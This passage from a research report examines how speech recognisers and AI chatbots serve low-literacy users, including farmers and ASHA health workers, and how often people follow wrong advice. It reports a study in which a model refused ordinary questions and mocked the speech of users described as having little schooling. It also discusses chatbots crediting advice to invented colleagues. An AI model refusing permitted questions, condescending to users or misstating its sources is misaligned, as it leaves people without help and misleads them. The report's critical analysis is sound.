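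Error rates in this test differed little by income and were slightly higher for richer speakers, possibly because they mixed in more English. This is mildly good news for low-literacy users, but the researchers recruited speakers through an online platform, screened them and did not report whether they could read.

### Dialects and tribal languages

Outside these fifteen languages, results are much worse. *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026) presents a speech recogniser for 65 Indian languages and dialects and compares it with Gemini 3 Flash, IndicConformer and a commercial system from the Indian company Sarvam. Of the 65, 44 are not officially supported by any of these three rivals. The paper gives error rates for 32 of those 44, and this table shows a selection, with the best result from any rival.

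| Language or dialect | SraVaani (%) | Best rival (%) | Test audio (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garo | 9.5 | 69.4 | 64 |
| Mizo | 25.3 | 39.2 | 21 |
| Bhojpuri | 34.8 | 45.0 | 125 |
| Magahi | 37.8 | 42.9 | 63 |
| Marwari | 39.7 | 47.5 | 23 |
| Chhattisgarhi | 40.3 | 52.2 | 89 |
| Chakma | 51.2 | 104.4 | 65 |
| Tulu | 57.3 | 75.3 | 7 |
| Sumi | 78.5 | 95.1 | 24 |
| Nyishi | 93.9 | 90.7 | 8 |

SraVaani's median word error rate across the 32 languages was about 51%. A recogniser that gets about half the words wrong can't support a service about medicines or money. The 32 languages do not include Gondi or Bhili.

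SraVaani's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because its training and test recordings came from the same collection. Its error rate is lower for Garo than for Hindi (14.0%), which is more likely to result from similarity between the Garo recordings than from unusually good recognition of Garo speech.

Gemini 3 Flash also performed differently on the two tests, making errors in 22.6% of Bhojpuri words in *Voice of India* and 45.0% in the test by Pulikodan and colleagues. For *Voice of India*, Bhogale and colleagues used telephone conversations and accepted several spellings, whereas Pulikodan and colleagues used descriptions of pictures and did not allow for spelling variants. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from spelling, but counting variants as errors does raise the error rate for languages that people spell in several ways. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a Hindi test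 with recordings from 102 districts, addresses this by supplying three independent transcripts of each recording. An operator comparing two speech recognisers should run both on the same calls, ideally its own.

### Lessons from farm advice

The teams that Collis and colleagues describe found Hindi, Swahili and English fairly easy to support, apart from farming words like "mushroom", but still had considerable difficulty with Bhojpuri in Bihar and Gikuyu in Kenya. Even a correct Hindi transcript could be mistranslated. People spell the word for paddy "dhaan" or "dhan", and translation models from Google and Bhashini sometimes translated it as "money". A farmer asking when to sow his paddy might then hear about loans. Such mistakes barely affect scores on general Hindi tests, because few people outside farming talk about paddy.

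In Kenya, partners collected 275 hours of Gikuyu speech from more than 500 farmers, validated 76 hours of it and trained what was then the best Gikuyu recogniser. It did much worse when combined with a translation model. Gikuyu writers put a mark over some vowels, and recognisers wrote that mark in different ways. A native speaker could immediately disregard the difference, but the translation models produced quite different English depending on which form they received. The recogniser had done very well when tested alone, so that test did not reveal the problem.

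Preparing the source documents took more work than the teams expected. Most good agricultural information was in English, and qualified staff had to check each document for errors, age and local relevance. Some manuals omitted important local crops or gave advice that did not suit the region, problems that translation could not fix. The right advice can also depend on what the farmer grew last season and which inputs he can afford, information that no manual contains.

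Callers also have to wait for spoken replies, which most teams struggled to deliver in under five seconds. One team cut its average delay 25-fold, from around four minutes to just under ten seconds. Extra checks on an answer add to the delay, and a farmer who hangs up during them gets no answer.

A correct answer can still fail if the farmer does not understand it. In a survey of more than 800 farmers who used the services, a third said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less schooling were more likely to say so. The share among smallholders may be higher, because 30% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification.

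### The same question from a different person

A model can also give a worse answer because of what it is told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B the same multiple-choice questions with and without short descriptions of the user. They used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. In one version, the descriptions were nearly identical except for the user's schooling and country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with no description and with two descriptions of a user from Iran.

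| Model and test | No description | Well educated | Little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's score on science questions fell 26 points, while GPT-4's hardly changed. Llama's result is harder to interpret because its science score also dropped to 67.4% for a well-educated American in this version, but stayed between 89% and 91% with six other descriptions of well-educated users. Something in the wording other than schooling may have lowered the score. In another version, with some descriptions written in rustic or broken English, all three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for users with little schooling.

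Refusals rose only in Claude, which declined 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little schooling, against 3.6% when it had no description of the user. It refused to tell a user from a Russian village on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs and suggested talking about his interests instead, though it answered correctly without a description. Some of its replies to less educated users mocked their speech. Since Claude could answer correctly, this is an alignment failure in the strict sense and not a lack of knowledge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect that biased training data and human feedback training are responsible, but they tested neither.

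Few callers begin by describing their education, and the researchers accept that the descriptions they used were caricatures. All the questions were in English. But an operator hoping for simpler answers may add a similar description to its instructions, such as "You are talking to farmers with little schooling". It should test whether that line also makes the answers less accurate.

MIT News' *Study* presented the result in February 2026 as one about leading AI models, though the models date from 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have repeated the test exactly on models from 2025 or 2026, and the most similar tests mostly find smaller effects. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 reword medical exam questions in the style of different users, then gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. It answered 82.4% correctly in the low-literacy wording and 83.4%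 when the original questions came with expert instructions. However, the rewording kept every symptom and test result, while a real patient who struggles to explain a problem may leave out an important symptom.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open-weight models on writing tasks, using English prompts of varying fluency. Raising one aspect of fluency, such as vocabulary, by one point on a four-point scale improved the answer's score by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five. Spelling mistakes mostly didn't affect the answers, but badly organised requests tended to get badly organised answers.

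A user's stated identity and dialect can have opposite effects on how often a model refuses to answer. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared the two in small models from Google and Alibaba, and found that stated identities led to more refusals while dialect wording led to almost none. The study varied race and nationality, not schooling, so it is only indirect evidence about farmers.

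The evidence on health literacy is mixed. *DischargeSim* (2025) simulated conversations with patients leaving hospital, and most models gave better responses to patients with high health literacy. *SymptomAI* (2026) involved real users. The accuracy of its suggested diagnoses did not differ with how well users thought they understood medical information, but it was slightly higher for those who felt confident finding health information online. These self-ratings may be unreliable, since people who misunderstand medical information may not know it.

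### Which gaps have narrowed

Accuracy has improved most clearly in written Hindi. In the 2025 education tests, five models averaged 70.9% in English, 63.1% in Hindi and 49.7% in Telugu, so Hindi reached about 89% of the English score and Telugu 70%. Anthropic now reports that Claude Fable 5.2's Hindi and Bengali scores on a general knowledge test are above 99% of its English score. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the strongest models have little left to gain in Hindi and Bengali on general knowledge questions. Collis and colleagues also found substantial gains from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in some but not all low-resource languages, and open models still lagged well behind.

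Better models can take over the translation step, as Collis and colleagues report for Hindi and Swahili. This should prevent some confusion between the words for paddy and money, but the models cannot recover a word that the speech recogniser has lost. Speech recognition is now probably a bigger obstacle for Bhojpuri speakers than gaps in the model's knowledge, and it rules out a spoken service for Nyishi speakers.

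Outdated documents remain a problem even for strong models. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions in each subject correctly without a document. When it received an outdated document, the old information overrode its answer in 74 of 83 medical cases. The figure for policy questions was 2 of 15, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 4% to 38%. Operators tell models to trust retrieved documents because retrieval normally makes an assistant more reliable. If a scheme's rules change and nobody replaces the old circular, that instruction can make a good model give an outdated answer. An expiry date on every document would let the operator remove old rules before a caller hears them.

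## Experiments: do people follow wrong advice?

A wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Accuracy tests cannot show how often that happens because they involve no users. To find out, experimenters mix wrong answers with right ones and record which ones people follow. No published experiment of this kind appears to have involved people who cannot read. The closest one involves ASHAs, village women who do health work after two to four weeks of training (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026, *We Are Tired of Explaining*). An ASHA who accepts a chatbot's mistake may pass it on to every family she advises.

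### One piece of advice in four voices

Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested whether a chatbot's apparent identity changes how people treat its advice. In August 2024 they showed 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan pictures of WhatsApp conversations in Hindi. The advice came from one of four bots, which differed in name, picture and manner of speaking.

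Asked when a baby should have the BCG vaccine, the neutral bot replied that it is due at birth, or within the first year if missed. The peer-group bot attributed the same advice to 84% of the ASHAs in the area. The peer-story bot attributed it to Radhika, a local ASHA. The health-department bot, which had the department's emblem as its picture, cited official guidelines. The researchers invented Radhika and the 84% figure, and they did not tell the ASHAs that the bots' underlying content was the same.

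Each ASHA first compared two pairs of bots and chose the one she preferred in each. She then read four more conversations and said whether she would follow the advice. Two dealt with clear questions, such as the timing of a vaccine. The other two dealt with ambiguous ones, where official guidance exists but is hard to carry out. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The correct answer is to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one is to stop. About half of all the answers were wrong.

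From the replies, Wadhwa and colleagues calculated overreliance, calibrated trust and two further measures: overall trust, the share of all answers that the ASHAs would follow, and appropriate trust, the share of correct ones. On the clear questions, the ASHAs followed 50 of 59 correct answers (84.7%) and 37 of 63 wrong ones (58.7%), so

calibrated trust = 84.7% − 58.7% = 26.0 percentage points

They followed 61.7% of wrong answers on the ambiguous questions. The table shows the results for each bot, with counts calculated from the percentages in the paper.

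| Bot | Clear: correct followed | Clear: wrong followed | Clear: calibrated trust (points) | Ambiguous: correct followed | Ambiguous: wrong followed | Ambiguous: calibrated trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 | 10 of 18 | 26.3 | 12 of 14 | 8 of 15 | 32.4 |
| Peer group | 13 of 15 | 8 of 14 | 29.5 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 15 | −8.6 |
| Peer story | 9 of 12 | 18 of 20 | −15.0 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 | −6.2 |
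| Health department | 19 of 21 | 1 of 11 | 81.4 | 16 of 18 | 1 of 14 | 81.8 |
| All four | 50 of 59 | 37 of 63 | 26.0 | 53 of 62 | 37 of 60 | 23.8 |

ASHAs followed 90% of the peer-story bot's wrong answers on clear questions and all of them on ambiguous ones. For the health-department bot, the figures were 9% and 7%. The ASHAs still followed about nine in ten of that bot's correct answers, so its official voice did not make them suspicious of everything it said.

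On clear questions, overall trust was highest for the peer-story bot (84.4%) and lowest for the health-department bot (62.5%). A developer who measured only how often ASHAs accepted advice would have picked the peer-story bot, whose errors the workers were least able to reject.

The 58.7% average combines results from four very different bots, and the peer-story bot happened to give nearly a third of the wrong answers. The average therefore does not estimate how often ASHAs would follow a wrong answer from any particular chatbot.

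### What tuning to preference would do

The ASHAs liked the peer-story bot best. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons, while the peer-group bot won 36, the neutral bot 22 and the health-department bot 11. All 19 ASHAs who compared the health-department bot with the neutral one chose the neutral one.

Of 20 ASHAs, 18 chose the peer-story bot over the health-department bot. The training formula from the theory section, which multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), gives a rough idea of what training on such choices would do. A nine-to-one preference makes the peer voice's score r higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. A model that started out using each voice half the time would, after training, use the peer voice in 90% of its answers with β at 1, and in nearly 99% with β at 2.

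Across both kinds of question, the ASHAs followed 34 of 36 wrong answers from the peer-story bot and 2 of 25 from the health-department bot. At those rates, they would follow about 51% of the model's wrong answers before training, 86% after training with β at 1, and 93% with β at 2, although the model would make the same number of mistakes in each case. These percentages are illustrative because the ASHAs compared whole bots, including the name and picture, and did not rate single answers.

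An operator could get the same result without any training, by trying two personas and keeping the one that users rate higher. The farm-advice services that Collis and colleagues describe reported high satisfaction among 800 farmers, with a net promoter score of about 60 (the share of users who would warmly recommend a service minus the share who would not). The farmers may well have had good reason to be satisfied, but a peer-story bot would probably score well on the same question whether its advice was right or wrong.

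The ASHAs' preference still matters because their reasons were practical. One said she could ask the peer-story bot about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. Another had once typed 1,000 vaccine vials instead of 100, and her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. After that, she stopped asking about her mistakes. A third found the health-department bot's paragraphs too heavy to read in the field. Measures of calibrated trust cover only the answers people receive, so a bot could score very well even if users did not ask their most important questions.

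Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the bot use peer stories while an ASHA is exploring a topic, and switch to official language with the guideline attached once she asks about a dose or a referral. They also suggest combining the two, by ending Radhika's story with a note that it matches the guidelines. They tested neither idea. The combination could backfire when the bot is wrong, because both a peer and the guidelines would seem to support the error.

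### Why the official voice may have helped

In interviews, the ASHAs said the formal tone interrupted them. One said the official style made her slow down and check the answer against what she already knew, which was how she noticed the mistake. Another said the way the bot spoke reminded her of her training days. ASHAs who were unsure treated the colleague's experience in the peer story as evidence. One explained, "She knows what happens in our kind of village."

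The wording suggests a further reason. When the bots are wrong, they give the same advice, but the health-department bot misstates guidelines that the ASHAs have studied, so they can compare its claim with what they remember. The peer-story bot reports that a colleague stopped counselling a family, which may be true of some colleague, and nothing in an ASHA's training contradicts it.

If this is right, the official voice protects people who already know the rules. The farmer in the constructed case doesn't know why PM-KISAN stops payments. If he heard in the ministry's voice that instalments were late across his district, he would have nothing to check the claim against and might trust it more. Government backing can increase trust in this way even among ASHAs. *ASHABot* (2024) reports that one user of a live chatbot trusted it because "whatever the government says is correct". Fraudsters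 who target the scheme's farmers also imitate official messages, so teaching people to be less careful when they hear an official voice would be risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues call the ASHAs' habit of believing a peer "situated trust" and do not consider it foolish. Other ASHAs know which families will refuse and which referrals will go through, and an ASHA usually rings one of them before she tries her supervisor. A colleague who gives bad advice also has to face her afterwards. The chatbot benefits from the colleague's credibility but is not answerable in the same way.

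On that view, training ASHAs to doubt their colleagues would damage something that works. It would be better to stop chatbots from inventing quotes from colleagues. An assistant that credits its advice to an invented Radhika misstates its source, even if the vaccine date is correct. An operator who wanted the warmth of a peer's story could collect real ones, with permission, and let the ASHA call the woman in the story.

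### How well the result holds up

The cells in the table are small, with 11 to 21 judgements each. Pooling both kinds of question, a 95% confidence interval for overreliance runs from about 81% to 99% for the peer-story bot and from 1% to 26% for the health-department bot. The exact percentages are therefore loose, but the ranges are nowhere near each other. Nearly all the judgements of any one bot also come from different women. (The design gives 61 per bot, while the percentages imply 58 for two bots and 64 for the other two, so a few ASHAs probably judged the same bot twice.)

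The paper mistakenly prints the same regression coefficients for the ambiguous questions as for the clear ones. The coefficients fit the clear questions. For the ambiguous ones, an ordinary regression of this type has no finite coefficient for the peer-story bot, because ASHAs followed all 16 of its wrong answers. The finding still holds in an exact test on the ambiguous questions alone. If the voice made no difference, the chance of a difference from the neutral bot at least this large would be about 1 in 400 for the peer-story bot and 1 in 70 for the health-department bot.

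The evidence that ambiguity made the ASHAs worse at spotting errors is much weaker. They followed 37 of 63 wrong answers on clear questions and 37 of 60 on ambiguous ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results differed much between clear and ambiguous questions only for the peer-group bot, which had just 29 judgements on each kind.

Which answers to the ambiguous questions count as wrong is also debatable. One ASHA pointed out that she sometimes cannot press a family that has become aggressive. An experienced worker might defend some of the answers that the researchers scored as errors. The same gap between the two bots appears on the clear questions, which don't have this problem.

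There were only five questions of each kind, and the researchers did not balance them perfectly across bots, so some bots may have been assigned wrong answers that were easier to spot. The paper gives no results by question, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than 80 points.

Wadhwa and colleagues describe their measure as behavioural because each ASHA made a decision instead of rating her trust. But she made it about a picture of a conversation, in front of a researcher, with no patient involved. Some ASHAs may have said yes to be polite, but that would raise the figures for every bot, so it cannot explain why they said no to the health-department bot's errors.

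None of the ASHAs had used a chatbot based on a language model before, and a single exchange cannot show how daily use would affect them. They might become more careful after catching a mistake, or they might get used to the official tone and stop pausing over the answers.

The women also differ from the low-literacy users this report covers. About 69% had middle- or high-school education and 18% had a degree. They had worked as ASHAs for 15 years on average, and the questions came from their own training course. The researchers read the instructions aloud to allow for differences in literacy, but the conversations were in text. People who cannot read and who know less about the subject would probably follow more wrong answers, though the experiment did not test this. More experienced and better-educated ASHAs tended to follow fewer wrong answers, but the differences were not statistically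 significant.

Wadhwa and colleagues give less weight to rejecting a correct answer than to following a wrong one, because an ASHA who rejects an answer falls back on her training, her supervisor and her peers. That is reasonable for routine questions. But if the correct answer is that a pregnant woman needs urgent referral, rejecting it could do as much harm as following a wrong answer. Calibrated trust gives the two errors equal weight, so an operator should look at both shares as well as the difference between them.

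### Results from other groups

High overreliance also occurs in groups other than ASHAs. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made teaching decisions with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and online participants 75.5%.

That study also had a group who saw no AI suggestions, and they were wrong significantly less often on the same questions. The ASHA experiment had no such group, and some of the ASHAs who followed a wrong answer may already have believed it, so part of the 58.7% may reflect gaps in training rather than the chatbot's influence. This doesn't affect the comparison between the four voices, because random assignment should have spread those beliefs evenly.

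Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people from persuasive but wrong explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment on medical diagnosis in which an AI system explained its answers. The explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Doctors' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation.

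If both changes start from the same baseline, explanations help laypeople overall only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 divided by 34). A strong model in English or Hindi may easily exceed that, but a spoken service in a language whose speech recogniser gets half the words wrong would not. Its users could be worse off with a fluent explanation than with a bare answer.

Laypeople may not notice when AI advice is poor. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants gave similar ratings to answers written by doctors and AI answers that doctors had marked as inaccurate.

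*The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that participants who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. It also found that scepticism and digital literacy helped people find the correct answer after the chatbot had misled them. People new to digital tools don't yet have that digital literacy.

Researchers use the term automation bias for people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. Its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether the user is accountable for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The interface had a striking effect in the ASHA experiment. The women had no accountability because nobody would check their decisions, and they might be more careful in real work.

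### Confident wording in different languages

People can also rely on a chatbot because it sounds sure. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, by Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, found that models are overconfident in all five languages tested, none of them Indian, as the theory section mentioned. The paper also tested how people respond, in every language except Mandarin.

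The researchers first gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language and prompted the models to express a degree of certainty. They then measured how often answers containing a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", were wrong. For GPT-4o, the most accurate of the three, 11% of strongly worded answers were wrong in English, 15% to 16% in French, German and Japanese, and 18% in Mandarin.

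For the second part, they recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Participants saw only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up. The researchers multiplied the two rates to get "overreliance risk", the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the person relies on it.

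| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong, GPT-4o (%) | 11.3 | 16.0 | 15.4 | 14.9 |
| Strongly worded answers people relied on (%) | 66.3 | 54.5 | 61.9 | 78.9 |
| Overreliance risk (%) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 11.7 |

This risk differs from the overreliance measured among ASHAs, which is a share of wrong answers only. Multiplying the rates also assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, since the participants never saw the rest of the answer and could not reject it for sounding wrong. That is plausible when the question is about the capital of a distant country, but less so when it is about a crop that a farmer has grown all his life.

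The Japanese result is the most useful one for designers. Models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the extra hedging did little to make people more careful. The same bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart, probably because "I think" is so common in Japanese that it carries little warning.

Hindi, Marathi or Bhojpuri speakers could react in either way. To find out, a developer would have to play them spoken answers with different expressions of doubt and record which ones make them check. Translating English hedges would not show this. The participants were also proficient in at least two languages and could choose to look an answer up. A caller who cannot read may need to make a day's trip to an office to check an answer, so he might understand the doubt and still follow the advice.

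### When bad choices cost money

A field experiment in a large Chinese public hospital followed real decisions across more than 10,000 outpatient visits, whereas the other experiments so far ask people what they would do. The researchers gave some patients a chatbot to consult before they saw the doctor. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports that clinical decisions then moved in the direction of the chatbot's advice. This shows that AI advice changes what happens in a clinic, but the experiment did not measure how often people follow bad advice, because the researchers did not plant errors.

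A trial in Kenya went further and measured income. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as poultry farms, food stalls and internet cafés. Half got a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4 and could ask it anything about their business. The other half got links to free training guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times about their revenue and profits.

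On average, the assistant made no detectable difference, but its effect varied with how well the business had been doing before the trial, a comparison the researchers had planned in advance. The final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those above it may have gained over 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, with p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain after correction for testing several outcomes.

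Both groups asked similar questions and received similar suggestions. But weaker performers more often acted on generic ideas such as cutting prices or buying advertising, according to the researchers' account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Stronger performers picked ideas that fitted their business. For example, one café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis of what people wrote, so it is less certain than the effect on income.

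One of the published conversations shows how hard it can be to tell good advice from bad. A milk seller in the weaker group had raised his prices after his supplier did, and customers were leaving. The assistant offered five ideas, and he asked for more about the fifth, flexible pricing. The assistant then listed bulk discounts, a loyalty scheme, payment plans and buy-one-get-one-free offers. None of this advice is false, and a shop with healthy margins might use any of it. But several of the suggestions could turn a small profit into a loss for a man whose costs had just gone up. The conversation does not show which he tried.

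The ASHA experiment's measure of overreliance works only for questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong. Much of the advice people want can't be marked this way, because the same suggestion can suit one user and ruin another, and the assistant often lacks the facts to know which user it is advising. The Kenyan assistant's instructions made this worse by asking for three to five strategies in every reply, which left users to choose among them.

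According to the appendix to the study by Otis and colleagues, the research team had also warned the owners at the start that the tool might give incorrect or unhelpful advice, and encouraged them to think carefully about what to adopt. Nobody received the assistant without the warning, so it may have prevented worse losses, though it clearly did not prevent all of them. Many services rely on a similar disclaimer, but a caller who cannot read may never learn of it unless the assistant says it aloud.

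These owners were not low-literacy users. Their median age was 26, and only 10% had never attended college. The harm appeared among educated people who could reread the advice at leisure. Accounts of their experience with AI conflict. The article for managers reports that 80% had never used a generative AI tool, while the appendix reports that 36% used ChatGPT at least once a week. Past business performance is also an imprecise measure of judgement, since a struggling owner may have had less money to carry out the better ideas.

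GPT-4 is now an old model. A current one might ask about margins before suggesting a discount, but its advice would still depend on what the user tells it. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that some evidence supports adding human coaches to address this. If there were enough extension workers, they could coach farmers.

### Farmer trials under way

Wrong farming advice can do damage quickly. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali farm-advice system, warns that a farmer may act at once on a fluent but incorrect recommendation about a chemical, especially if no extension officer is within reach. The system's developers tested how it behaves, but not how it affects farmers. Three randomised trials in Africa should soon provide evidence on farmers themselves.

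*Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a trial of FarmerChat in Nakuru County, Kenya. Each village gets help installing the app, a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, both, or neither. A related trial in the Oromia region of Ethiopia, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), compares villages where extension workers learn to use the app, villages where they also introduce it to farmers, and villages where neither happens.

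The Nigerian trial in *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) addresses a different question. Every household gets a chatbot that advises on fertiliser for maize in the local language. One group receives a single estimate of the return on fertiliser. The other three also learn how much the return could vary with weather and prices, and two of those three get extra help understanding risk.

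| | Kenya | Ethiopia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 | 317 | 240 |
| Planned sample | 3,000 | About 2,600 farming households and 317 extension workers | 1,680 households |
| Trial ends | 31 March 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 31 December 2027 |
| Main outcomes | Use of farm advice, knowledge, adoption of good practices, say in decisions | Use of the app, knowledge, confidence, adoption of improved practices, productivity | Fertiliser use, trust, satisfaction, say in decisions, yield and profit margin |
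| Wrong advice followed, or harm from it, listed as an outcome | No | No | No |

The Kenyan and Ethiopian trials should show whether FarmerChat helps farmers on average, which is what a government most needs to know when deciding whether to pay for such a service. Their productivity and income figures would also reveal widespread harm, but the trials are poorly suited to finding severe harm to a few people.

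According to its registration, the Ethiopian trial can reliably detect a change in average farm revenue of about 21%. If wrong advice cost one farmer in twenty half of a year's revenue, average revenue would fall by only 2.5%, too little for the trial to detect, and modest gains among the other nineteen would cancel it out. The Kenyan business trial detected harm to some participants because its researchers had decided beforehand to analyse weaker and stronger performers separately. The public registrations of the farmer trials don't mention separate analyses by schooling or literacy, though fuller plans may exist.

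Some of the outcome measures could even record a failure as a success. A farmer who follows a wrong recommendation without hesitation may score high on confidence in the Ethiopian trial or on trust in the Nigerian study. The measure of ASHAs' overall trust in the peer-story bot had the same defect. The Ethiopian trial will also measure anxiety about technology, but a farmer who doesn't know the advice was wrong has no reason to feel anxious.

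The Nigerian design comes closest to testing calibrated trust, because the chatbot describes uncertainty more honestly to some farmers than to others. If the rains fail, the researchers can compare farmers who heard a single figure with those who heard a range. But the trial cannot show whether any of the farmers would have done better without a chatbot, because every group has one.

Researchers can measure overreliance with invented cases, since it would be wrong to give farmers false advice about a real harvest. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan that deliberately gave some doctors erroneous AI recommendations and others error-free ones. Wadhwa and colleagues told each ASHA at the end of her session that some answers had been deliberately inaccurate. A survey team could play farmers a few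 recorded answers, some of them wrong, ask which they would follow, and then correct the errors. Using recordings would include people who cannot read, who could not have taken part in the ASHA experiment because its conversations were in text.

Mistakes that the chatbot makes on its own are also evidence. The Ethiopian researchers already plan to use data from the app. Agronomists could check a sample of its answers for errors, and the survey team could ask the farmers who received wrong answers what they did. A simple comparison between these farmers and everyone else would be misleading, because farmers with unusual crops or dialects probably get more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that farmers followed would still be useful to know. The trial will use the app until the end of 2027, which leaves time to add these questions.

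## Field studies: health workers, farmers and welfare applicants

The farmer trials have not yet published results, but smaller studies have followed people using assistants in their own work. The most detailed one examined ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot that answers ASHAs' questions in Hindi by text or voice. Khushi Baby, a non-profit in Rajasthan, built it with Microsoft Research and offered it to 20 ASHAs in Salumbar district for 107 days in 2024.

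Most of these women could read. Fifteen of the 18 the researchers interviewed had finished at least twelfth grade, though some found Hindi hard to type. The trial is mainly evidence about intermediaries, since each ASHA serves about 1,000 people who may act on what she tells them.

### Nurses as back-up

ASHABot's designers tried to provide the expert check that users cannot do themselves. The software searches for an answer to an ASHA's question in documents that doctors have selected, mainly official training manuals and government guidelines, and GPT-4 writes a reply from the search results. If the documents contain no answer, the chatbot tells the ASHA that it has none and forwards the question to several auxiliary nurse-midwives, who supervise ASHAs and have 18 months' training. Once at least three nurses have replied, the chatbot sends the ASHA the answer that most of them gave. Doctors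 can then approve adding that answer to the documents.

According to *ASHABot*, the paper on the trial, the ASHAs asked 1,612 questions that the software classed as clinical. The software answered 1,348 itself and forwarded 264 to the 15 nurses, who agreed on answers to 19. Those answers took about 59 hours on average to arrive, and by then the ASHA had usually found the answer another way.

The nurses saw only questions that ASHABot had declined to answer. Even if they had responded quickly, they would not have seen the wrong answers it gave confidently, which were the larger problem. The hospital chatbot for cataract patients, which uses an earlier version of the same software, sends every answer to a doctor. ASHABot's developers dropped that step to avoid burdening the nurses.

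In a pilot, Khushi Baby's field workers checked 299 of the chatbot's answers and found nine inaccurate, three of them because government documents contradicted each other. At that rate, about 40 of the 1,348 answers in the trial would have been wrong. The number could be higher, since two doctors who reviewed separate samples gave average accuracy scores of 94% and 85%. The research team and Khushi Baby's staff also monitored conversations during the trial but did not report how many errors they found.

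### What the back-up cost

The software sent the nurses 6,915 requests for help. They agreed to look at 1,491 and sent 788 messages. That comes to 364 requests and 41 messages for each answer that reached an ASHA. Nobody measured the time this took, but if each message took two minutes, the nurses would have spent about 26 hours, or 83 minutes per delivered answer.

The nurses had little reason to do more. Nobody paid them for it, and some thought that experienced ASHAs should already know the answers. Others ignored questions they couldn't answer because they worried that admitting ignorance would count against them. Many questions were also too vague to answer. An ASHA might ask for a medicine dose without mentioning whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and the nurse had no way to ask her.

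The nurses corrected some speech recognition errors. The software once transcribed "vajan" ("weight") as "bhajan" ("devotional song"), and they answered correctly because they could play the original recording. But when it transcribed the name of the BCG vaccine as "BCC", one nurse assumed this was a vaccine she hadn't heard of and skipped the question. Nurses were also reluctant to play recordings in public.

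The supervisors in the trial were busy and weren't paid to check answers, so the results don't show that expert checking is unaffordable. The 20 ASHAs together asked about 15 clinical questions a day. A full-time checker who needed two minutes per answer could review 240 a day, enough for about 320 ASHAs. Two minutes may be optimistic, and a correction helps only if it arrives before the ASHA has acted. Still, an operator could afford to check a good share of answers this way, starting with those about doses and referrals.

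Whoever checks the chatbot's answers would also need to be more reliable than the chatbot. When ASHABot advised taking iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach, one ASHA doubted it because she believed women should take them at night after food. She asked her nurse, who agreed with her. According to the researchers, the chatbot was right, so checking led her to reject a correct answer.

### How the ASHAs handled doubtful answers

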